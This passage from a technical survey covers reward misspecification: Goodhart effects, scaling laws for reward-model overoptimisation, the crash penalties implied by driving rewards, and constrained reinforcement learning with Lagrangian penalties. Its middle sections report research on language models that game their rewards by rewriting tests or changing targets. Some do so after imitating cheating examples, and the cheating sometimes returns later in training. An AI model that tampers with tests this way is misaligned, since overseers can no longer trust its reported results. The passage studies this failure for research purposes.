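Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. The first is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute as it was. A suitable proxy then rises only when the true value does, but it is hard to stop a robot from affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the proxy to count whatever people currently value most relative to the resources it takes. Small steps then improve the true value, provided that the robot never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining anything from it. In the example, the hospital would reward promptness up to x = 5 and then stop or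 change the reward, so it would have to notice when it reached that point.

### Experiments from 2022 and 2023

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a faulty reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks received less true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour.

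One of the traffic rewards favoured high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks let the car they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered the one waiting, but it also raised the average commute time, because the people in the stopped car were stuck. A designer who tested only small networks would not have seen this problem.

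The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most settings, including some where the true reward fell, so checking the correlation would not have caught every problem. But the researchers wrote the faulty rewards themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers' mistakes do harm. One of the five is also debatable. Larger networks reduced the health risk to diabetic patients but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the researchers made the cost of treatment the true objective.

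Gao and colleagues measured the same effect with rewards learned from comparisons. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

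A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to explain what they found. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt. The first two each come up 49% of the time and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature raises its score. The proxy gives the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly and makes a mistake only about the rare one. Best-of-*n* sampling then gives these averages:

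| Answers sampled | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With a few samples, the proxy mostly helps to choose the better of the common answers, but with a hundred, the rare answer almost always appears and the proxy ranks it highest.

Gao and colleagues found similar curves and fitted formulas to them. They measured how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each answer. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward was

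$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling would reach its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5 and lose the whole gain by d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

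Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than guessing. Making the language model itself larger had little effect. The 1.2 and 6 billion parameter models reached their highest gold reward at almost the same distance, which doesn't fit the pattern that Pan and colleagues found, though two sizes are too few for a firm comparison. A penalty on the KL divergence, which developers often add to prevent over-optimisation, worked no better than stopping early. The experiment also leaves out any error in how the gold model imitates human judgement.

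In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same rise and fall in small environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one of each pair as the true reward and built proxies at various distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, but it shows that the effect can occur without a language model or a carefully chosen error in the proxy.

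They also give a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point, set by how often it takes each action in each state, and together the points fill a shape with flat sides. Every reward rises steadily in one direction across this shape. In a room, for example, the true reward might rise to the north and the proxy in a direction 60° east of north. Someone who starts in the middle and follows the proxy moves half a metre north for each metre walked, until they reach a wall that runs 30° south of east. Sliding along the wall still raises the proxy, but each metre now takes them half a metre south, so the true reward falls.

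This gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle θ. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it could be as much as θ + φ away from the true one. Training should stop once this sum exceeds 90°, because the true reward may then be falling. In the room, θ is 60°, so the walker stops on reaching the wall. During training, the designer can tell that the sum has passed 90° when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its greatest possible rate.

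The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might fall. It also needs a correct upper bound on θ, so a designer who underestimates how wrong the reward is may get no protection.

### Whether the patterns still hold

Gao's formula has held up beyond the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then worked out how far to optimise with a given amount of data. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

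$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed. Optimising beyond about log M therefore adds risk without adding much benefit. Data helps only slowly, too: under this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. A curve based on log M itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth.

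The true reward does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while its proxy reward rose. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, so accuracy can fall even when the model stays close to its starting point. On a larger set of 320 questions, the full training run turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

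*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment in which both the proxy reward and the true reward can be measured exactly. A model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and write it into a program that comes with a test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass the test by changing the target or rewriting the test.

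When the researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the loophole was open to them throughout. The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, before applying reinforcement learning. The cheating rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, then rose above 96% during reinforcement learning. True reward levelled off or fell as cheating spread. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated. When the researchers repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B without the cheating examples, it did not learn to cheat and solved about 78% of the problems.

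Cheating can also return after it seems to have stopped. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that learned to program in an environment where they could rewrite the tests. In the first ten or so steps, they tried to cheat but mostly failed. They then turned to honest solutions, and a check at step 20 would have made it look as if training had fixed the problem. After about step 25, they cheated again, this time successfully. The pattern appeared in five repetitions with each model.

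The evidence on capability is now mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests for combinations of them. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so they had a smaller gap between the two scores. The gap was larger for longer programs, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

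Zhao and colleagues' term for this gap, reward hacking, is too strong. As Khalifa and colleagues point out, a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of ordinary mistakes, which weaker models make more often. Still, SpecBench differs from the traffic simulation in a way that may explain the opposite trends. In SpecBench, a correct program passes all the visible tests, so a more skilful agent can earn full marks without cheating. In the traffic simulation, stopping the car earned a higher score than letting it merge, so a more skilful agent had a reason to stop it.

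### Imperfect rewards that work

Many faulty rewards do no harm. Pan and colleagues wrote nine, and with four of them the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. One of the four rewarded a plane in the game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward did not rise and then fall in about four runs out of five.

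The size of a proxy's errors is a poor guide to whether it is safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every output's true reward. Its scores could be far from the true rewards, but optimising it would still select the same output. The three-answer proxy scores only the third answer wrongly, and that answer appears just 2% of the time, but heavy optimisation makes it the usual result. The same proxy would be harmless if the model could never produce that answer.

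It is more useful to ask whether any behaviour available to the agent scores higher than the one the designer wants. If so, as in the highway example, greater skill and longer training both make bad outcomes more likely. If good behaviour already earns the top score, as in Countdown-Code, the result depends on whether the agent finds it easier to behave well or to cheat, and on what it has learned to do before. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that cheated without having seen examples of cheating, changed the target to match a sum it could work out.

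The outcome also depends on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that even a proxy with little information can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Likewise, the promptness reward helps a hospital whose robot can't go much beyond x = 5, but does harm if the hospital buys a faster robot.

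## The price of a crash in reward functions for driving

The hospital robot's first reward had no penalty for hitting anyone, but researchers who train simulated cars usually include one for crashing. The size of that penalty relative to the reward for a successful trip implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody meant to make one. Knox and colleagues calculated these implied judgements in their survey of driving rewards, published in a journal in 2023.

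They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of these closely, all from 2017 to 2020, and wrote to the researchers for details the papers had left out.

### Eight checks on a reward

The survey applies eight checks, which work equally well on a cost function. Failing any of the first five means the reward is flawed, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

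| Check | What it detects | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how the car drives rather than for outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | A higher return for the run that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | More risk accepted than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in a trained policy that earns extra reward | One mild case |
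| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward adjusted until one learning algorithm behaved well | 8 of 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing reward term, discount factor, time step or condition for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

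Shaping terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, and none separated it from the reward for outcomes or discussed whether it was safe. The one loophole was in a racing game, where the car missed the best line through the track because its reward favoured the middle.

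The count of missing attributes is more subjective, because Knox and colleagues compared each reward function with their own list, which includes fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and obeying the law. Some of these would be hard to add to a reward function. For example, the penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, time in court and possibly prison, which have no common unit.

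### A crash or a parked car

The second check compares two runs. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test gave the run with the crash a higher return. They could not test the tenth because crashes appeared to be impossible in its task.

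The table shows the estimated returns for five of the nine, without discounting.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The 2017 reward gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for a crash that destroyed the car, the same amount it gave for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Leaving the lane in the crash subtracted another 2 points. The 2018 city reward subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car earned 60 points every tenth of a second, so it made up for that penalty in less than a fifth of a second.

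Both rewards give half the credit for half a trip, which is a poor measure of what passengers want. A taxi service that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the second. A car that crashes halfway has also made half the progress, and in seven of the nine rewards the credit for that progress outweighed the penalty for the crash.

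### From an indifference point to kilometres per crash

The other two rewards put the three runs in the right order, with the crash last and arrival first. The third check measures how much risk they accept. The continuity axiom guarantees an indifference point, here the chance of success *p* at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. With *G* as the return of a run:

$$G_{\text{park}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

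Rearranging this gives the number of completed trips for each crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G_{\text{park}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}}-G_{\text{park}}}$$

If a trip is *L* kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, each crash also adds half a trip to the distance driven. At the indifference point, the car therefore drives this far per crash:

$$L\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

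Suppose staying parked returns 0, completing a 10 km trip returns 100 and crashing halfway returns −50. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected returns when the ratio of completed trips to crashes is 50/100, or one to two, so *p*, the probability of arriving, is one third. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km and include two crashes, or one crash every 10 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes slightly less often than that has a higher expected return than one that stays parked.

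The penalty behind these numbers may have looked severe to whoever chose it. If the car earns 10 points per kilometre, it has 50 points by the halfway mark, so a return of −50 means the crash penalty was 100 points, as much as the car earns on a whole successful trip.

If the designer wants driving to be worthwhile only when the car can go a million kilometres between crashes, which is 100,000 trips, the ratio has to be 99,999.5. With a reward of 100 for a successful trip, a crash must return −9,999,950. Few people would arrive at that number by adjusting the reward until the car seemed to drive well.

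### Comparison with human drivers

The intersection reward took away 10 points for a collision, gave 1 for getting across and took away 0.01 for each fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated that the manoeuvre was about 20 metres long and took four seconds. At the indifference point, the car makes about five successful crossings for each crash, which is one crash every 110 metres. The crowd-driving reward was the strictest of the nine, at one crash every 1.02 km. (The survey's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but the stated penalty and the 1.02 km both correspond to −2,342.)

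For comparison, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives US drivers aged 16 and 17 a rate of 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their sixties had the lowest rate, about one every 670,000 km. Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash about once every 3,000 km, assuming that drinking multiplies the risk by 37.

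None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Knox and colleagues say that even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their estimate for drunk teenagers, and the figures above give a ratio closer to 3,000. The comparison is rough, because police never hear about many minor crashes, and crossing an intersection is riskier per kilometre than ordinary driving. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

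The result for the strictest reward is less secure, because it depends on the return for staying parked. This reward has no positive terms, so a parked car loses points only for the time that passes. Knox and colleagues counted two minutes of lost points, a time limit that the original researchers had used only to stop long simulations. If a car that never sets out scored 0 instead, even a perfect trip would score worse than parking. With the same change, the intersection reward would rank driving level with parking at one crash every 260 metres instead of every 110. The seven rewards that ranked the crash above parking would still do so, because all seven gave the crash a positive return.

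### Penalties that teach a car not to move

A practical reason to keep the penalty small is that a large one can stop the car from learning to drive. If a crash returns −10 million, a beginner that crashes on half its trips averages about −5 million, compared with 0 for staying parked. The learning algorithm would correctly favor staying parked, but a car that never drives gets no practice and never becomes safe. When a crash returns −50, driving is worthwhile as long as the car crashes on fewer than two trips in three, whereas at −10 million it has to crash on fewer than about one trip in 100,000.

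*DriveMind* (2025), which compares several driving rewards, describes similar behaviour. Under a reward with large safety penalties, cars drove comfortably but often too cautiously. Under another, which penalised collisions and gave nothing for progress, the best strategy was often to stay still. The second case is weaker evidence against heavy penalties, because a car that gets no reward for progress would stay parked even if the penalty were small.

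Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or use a safe form of shaping. They add that the largest penalty a learner can handle depends on its skill, so a penalty that suits a beginner will be too small once the car improves. The reward that defines the task shouldn't depend on the car's current skill. They suggest fixing the true penalty first, then starting training with a much smaller one and raising it gradually to the true value.

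This separates what the designer wants from what a beginner can learn from, but the survey doesn't test it. A gradual increase also leaves averages over the training data very noisy. Near the target, the car crashes about once in 100,000 trips, so most batches contain no crashes and an occasional batch contains a loss of ten million points.

*CORAL* (2026) changes its reward weights as training moves to harder stages, but it also raises the bonus for reaching the goal by 40% of its starting value per stage. Unless the crash penalty grows at least as fast, the implied tolerance for crashes rises as the car improves, which is the opposite of what Knox and colleagues recommend.

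### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer rewards have fixed some of these flaws. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual mixture of shaping terms with a reward for the percentage of the route completed. Minor violations such as speeding reduce this reward, and a collision ends the run. A whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't earn more by going round in circles.

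Their experiments also show why they wanted to avoid shaping. An older reward, Roach, gave cars points for keeping to a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Some cars learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red, because they could then earn points by standing still, without risking a collision. With larger training batches, cars trained on Roach often didn't drive at all.

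The *CaRL* reward still fails the second check. A collision ends the drive and deducts only 1 point, so crashing halfway returns about 49 and staying parked returns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept this penalty small on purpose, so that an untrained car wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. The trained car nevertheless hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as one trained on Roach, but it also had 30 times as much training data, so the reward can't explain the whole difference.

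The low collision rate is possible because the indifference point compares driving with staying parked, while a car in training mostly chooses between different ways of driving. A car that can finish the route loses 51 points by crashing halfway, so it has good reason to avoid crashing. But when the safest choice is not to drive, as in thick fog, setting out still scores higher than staying parked as long as the car can expect to cover more than 1% of the route before it crashes.

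Self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, gives even stronger evidence that a lenient reward can produce careful driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a system called Gigaflow to train a policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres in simulation between collisions or departures from the road.

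Sisask and colleagues trained their own cars with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is *C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *C* is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs from car to car. At 10 metres per second, the highest possible penalty is 2 points, which equals the reward for about 40 seconds of progress. If *C* is at least 0.5, a crash also ends the run, so the car loses its future rewards too. The researchers deliberately kept the penalties low because they wanted some of the simulated drivers to be careless.

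A small crash penalty does more damage when safety takes time or effort. In the 10 km example, a crash returns 150 points less than a successful trip. A precaution that takes 1 point off each trip is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 150. A car that crashes once in 200 trips, or roughly every 2,000 km, would score higher without the precaution, even if the precaution would prevent every crash. If a crash returned −10 million, the same precaution would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a crash by more than about 1 in 10 million.

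Other recent rewards still penalize crashes lightly. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0 and the smaller terms are left out, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car completes more than 0.6 trips (15/25) for each pedestrian it hits. Because this is a method for safe reinforcement learning, the reward may not be the only thing that protects pedestrians.

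In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), any 3.2-second stretch of driving that includes a collision scores −5, and a stretch without one earns points for progress. Within a single stretch, crashing therefore scores worse than standing still. Over a longer drive, a car that earns more than 5 points before it crashes scores better than one that never moves. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains cars on two versions of a reward, with collision weights of 0.5 and 3.0, a sixfold difference in the penalty for a crash.

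Shaping is still common too. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and penalises distance from the centre of the lane. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a term for smooth steering and subtracts 10 points for an accident, which can mean a dangerous stop as well as a collision. These papers are not a systematic sample, so they can't show whether the flaws have become rarer. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) still complain that reward design gets too little attention, and that researchers have long treated safety as only a penalty for collisions, ignoring the risky driving that leads up to them.

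Loopholes also remain. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a line on the road at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. They inspected 110 red-light violations from tests in another simulator. Most happened because the two simulators defined a violation differently, but in about 16% of them the car had swerved around the line into the oncoming lane.

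## Safety as a penalty or as a separate cost with a limit

A designer who chooses a penalty for crashing has to guess how often the trained car will then crash. Alternatively, the designer can set a limit on crashes and let the training algorithm find the penalty. The standard way to formalize a problem with such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

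A designer can count several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of a policy π, J_k(π) its expected total cost of kind *k*, and d_k the limit on that cost. With *K* kinds of cost, the task is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,K$$

A policy is feasible if it stays within every cost limit. Any feasible policy ranks above any infeasible one, regardless of reward, and reducing a feasible policy's costs further does not improve its rank.

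### How training finds a price

Suppose the hospital robot can take two routes. The fast route earns 10 points and causes 0.3 collisions on average, while the slow route earns 6 points and causes none. The hospital allows an average of at most 0.1 collisions per delivery. If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction *q* of its deliveries, its expected return is 6 + 4*q* and its expected number of collisions is 0.3*q*. The limit means *q* can be at most one third, so the best policy takes the fast route a third of the time, for an expected return of 7.33.

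The Lagrangian method finds such policies by turning each limit into a penalty and adjusting the size of the penalty during training. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda),\qquad \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\big(J_k(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

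Each λ_k, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of cost. If a policy exceeds a limit, a high enough price can push its score as low as one likes, so the policy with the best worst-case score has to be feasible. For the robot, the score is

$$\mathcal{L}=6+4q-\lambda(0.3q-0.1)=6+0.1\lambda+q\,(4-0.3\lambda)$$

When λ is below 4/0.3, or about 13.3 points per collision, the last bracket is positive, so the robot does best by always taking the fast route and scores 10 − 0.2λ. When λ is above 4/0.3, it does best by always taking the slow route and scores 6 + 0.1λ. The robot's best score is lowest when λ equals 4/0.3, where it is about 7.33, the return of the best feasible policy.

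An algorithm doesn't know this price in advance, so it searches for it by repeating three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while with any ordinary method, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero.

In the third step, λ changes by a step size multiplied by the difference between the cost and the limit. With a step size of 20 and a robot that always learns the better route before the next change, training would go like this:

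| Price per collision | Better route | Collisions minus limit | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | +0.2 | 4 |
| 4 | fast | +0.2 | 8 |
| 8 | fast | +0.2 | 12 |
| 12 | fast | +0.2 | 16 |
| 16 | slow | −0.1 | 14 |
| 14 | slow | −0.1 | 12 |

From then on, the penalty cycles through 12, 16 and 14. The robot takes the fast route in one round out of three, which is the right share, but within each round it always takes the same route. An engineer who stopped training after a round at 12 would get a robot with 0.3 collisions per delivery. Smaller steps keep the penalty closer to 13.3, but no fixed penalty makes a mixture of the two routes better than both of them. Roy and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't choose at random, while a constrained one may need a policy that does.

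### What a limit fixes that a price does not

The same price of 13.3 matches every limit between 0 and 0.3 collisions, so knowing the price doesn't tell the hospital how many collisions to expect. A price of 13 leads to 0.3 collisions per delivery and a price of 14 to none. If the hospital settled on 14, later changes to the building or the reward could also undo its choice:

| Situation | Collisions at a price of 14 | Collisions with a limit of 0.1 | Price that matches the limit |
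|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0 | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| Fast route returns 12 points | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Fast route causes 0.2 collisions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Fast route causes 0.5 collisions | 0 | 0.1 | 8 |

With a fixed penalty per collision, the number of collisions varies with conditions, whereas a limit caps that number however much reward the robot must give up to stay under it. If a collision only scrapes paint off the robot and the repair is worth 14 points, the penalty is the better choice, because the robot should use the fast route more when it becomes safer. But if the hospital has promised its staff that collisions will stay below some rate, only the limit will keep them below it when conditions change.

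A limit can also let the robot cause collisions for almost no extra reward. Suppose the slow route returned 9.99 points instead of 6. The robot would still take the fast route a third of the time, because it returns 0.01 points more and the limit allows it. The matching penalty is now 0.033 points per collision, which nobody at the hospital would have agreed to. Using both a penalty and a limit would prevent this, but the designer would then have to choose both numbers.

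Both approaches also depend on detecting the harm. A penalty triggered by a detector applies only to the harm it detects, much as the expected punishment in the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime depends on the chance of being caught.

### The case for keeping safety apart from the task

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained problems as the standard way to write safety requirements for learning agents in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They point out that safety engineers already think in these terms when they try to keep a system away from circumstances that lead to harm. They argue that a designer who uses a penalty cannot check before training whether it is too small to keep the agent safe or so large that the agent learns nothing. They add that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, which matters if it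 learns among people.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that is penalized for each collision. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of the size of the penalty, and the algorithm raises the penalty until the car meets that rate.

The second fault is harder to fix. The robot in the example above exceeded its limit for the first four rounds of training because the penalty for collisions started at zero, and the algorithm needed collisions to learn that this was too low. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that many standard methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A limit specifies what training should achieve, but the agent still needs another way to avoid harm during training.

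Ray and colleagues also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. In the main experiments, each run lasted 1,000 steps, every step with an unsafe interaction added a cost of 1, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per run. The researchers compared several algorithms across the 18 environments that contained hazards. The table gives each result as a share of the result for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs.

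| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 24% | 3% |
| TRPO, another standard algorithm | 109% | 113% |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 33% | 2% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 78% | 59% |

CPO calculates a new penalty at each update instead of gradually adjusting the old one. The Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within the limit, but they lost at least two thirds of the return. A four-legged robot got almost no return with either method, although ordinary training had taught it to walk and complete tasks. So even with a limit, the agent may fail to learn the task, which is the danger Ray and colleagues see in large penalties. These results come from three runs per environment with hand-tuned settings. They also date from 2019, and better algorithms could make the loss much smaller.

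Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They argue that developers can learn costs from human data, as they do with rewards, and that separating what to do from what to avoid should make instructions easier to learn. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching it to assemble another.

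They present these benefits as conjectures, and their experiments don't test them. Reuse would help the hospital, which could also apply its cost for contact to a cleaning robot. But any mistakes in the cost would carry over too. If the cost didn't cover drip stands, both robots could knock them over. Some rules would also need changing for a new task, since a robot that helps patients out of bed has to touch them.

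### Writing more of the task as constraints

Limits can describe ordinary behaviour as well as safety. Roy and colleagues wanted a simpler way to specify how computer-controlled game characters should behave. They first tested how hard it is to do this with penalties. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying off lava at least 99% of the time and having energy left at least 99% of the time. The reward included a penalty for each kind of lapse, and they tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

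With only the marker requirement, the agent met it at every penalty size, and at many sizes it also performed well at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 combinations worked. With all three requirements, none of the 343 did. A finer search or an expert's guess might have found a combination that worked, but searching quickly becomes impractical as requirements are added, because each combination required training an agent for three million steps.

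Roy and colleagues make limits easier to choose by setting the cost to 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of time spent on that behaviour, so a designer can write "at most 1% of the time on lava" as a limit of 0.01. With other kinds of cost, the designer may have no idea what limit is reasonable. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find the typical range of costs.

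With many limits, training can become unstable if the agent takes a long time to learn to meet one of them, because the penalty weight on that limit keeps growing. Roy and colleagues therefore make the penalty weights and the weight on the main reward add up to 1. This can leave the main task with almost no weight while the agent searches for a policy that meets every limit, so they suggest making success at the task another constraint.

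Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further: they set the reward to zero and wrote the whole task as constraints. Their Sony-built robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, had to stand up from a random pose. By the end of the run, each joint had to be within a thousandth of a radian or metre of its target and the body nearly level. The robot also had to avoid falling over, touching the floor with its body or swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. The algorithm adjusted the weight of each constraint during training.

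In simulation, this robot reached the upright pose, while robots trained on five hand-written rewards did not. The policy also worked on the real robot without further training. Ishihara and colleagues are careful not to claim that every possible reward would have failed. Their comparison is somewhat uneven, because each of the five rewards had only a pose term and a penalty for falling, so the constraints specified the desired behavior in more detail.

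When the weights on the constraint terms are held fixed, the problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the weighted sum of those terms. The method sets the weights automatically, whereas the search over 343 combinations had failed to find suitable ones. The designer still has to decide which quantities to constrain and where to set the thresholds. A speed limit of 2 radians per second is easier to discuss with a mechanical engineer than a weight of −0.0002 on squared torque, but the method would enforce a badly chosen limit just as it would a good one.

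### Calculating the penalty instead

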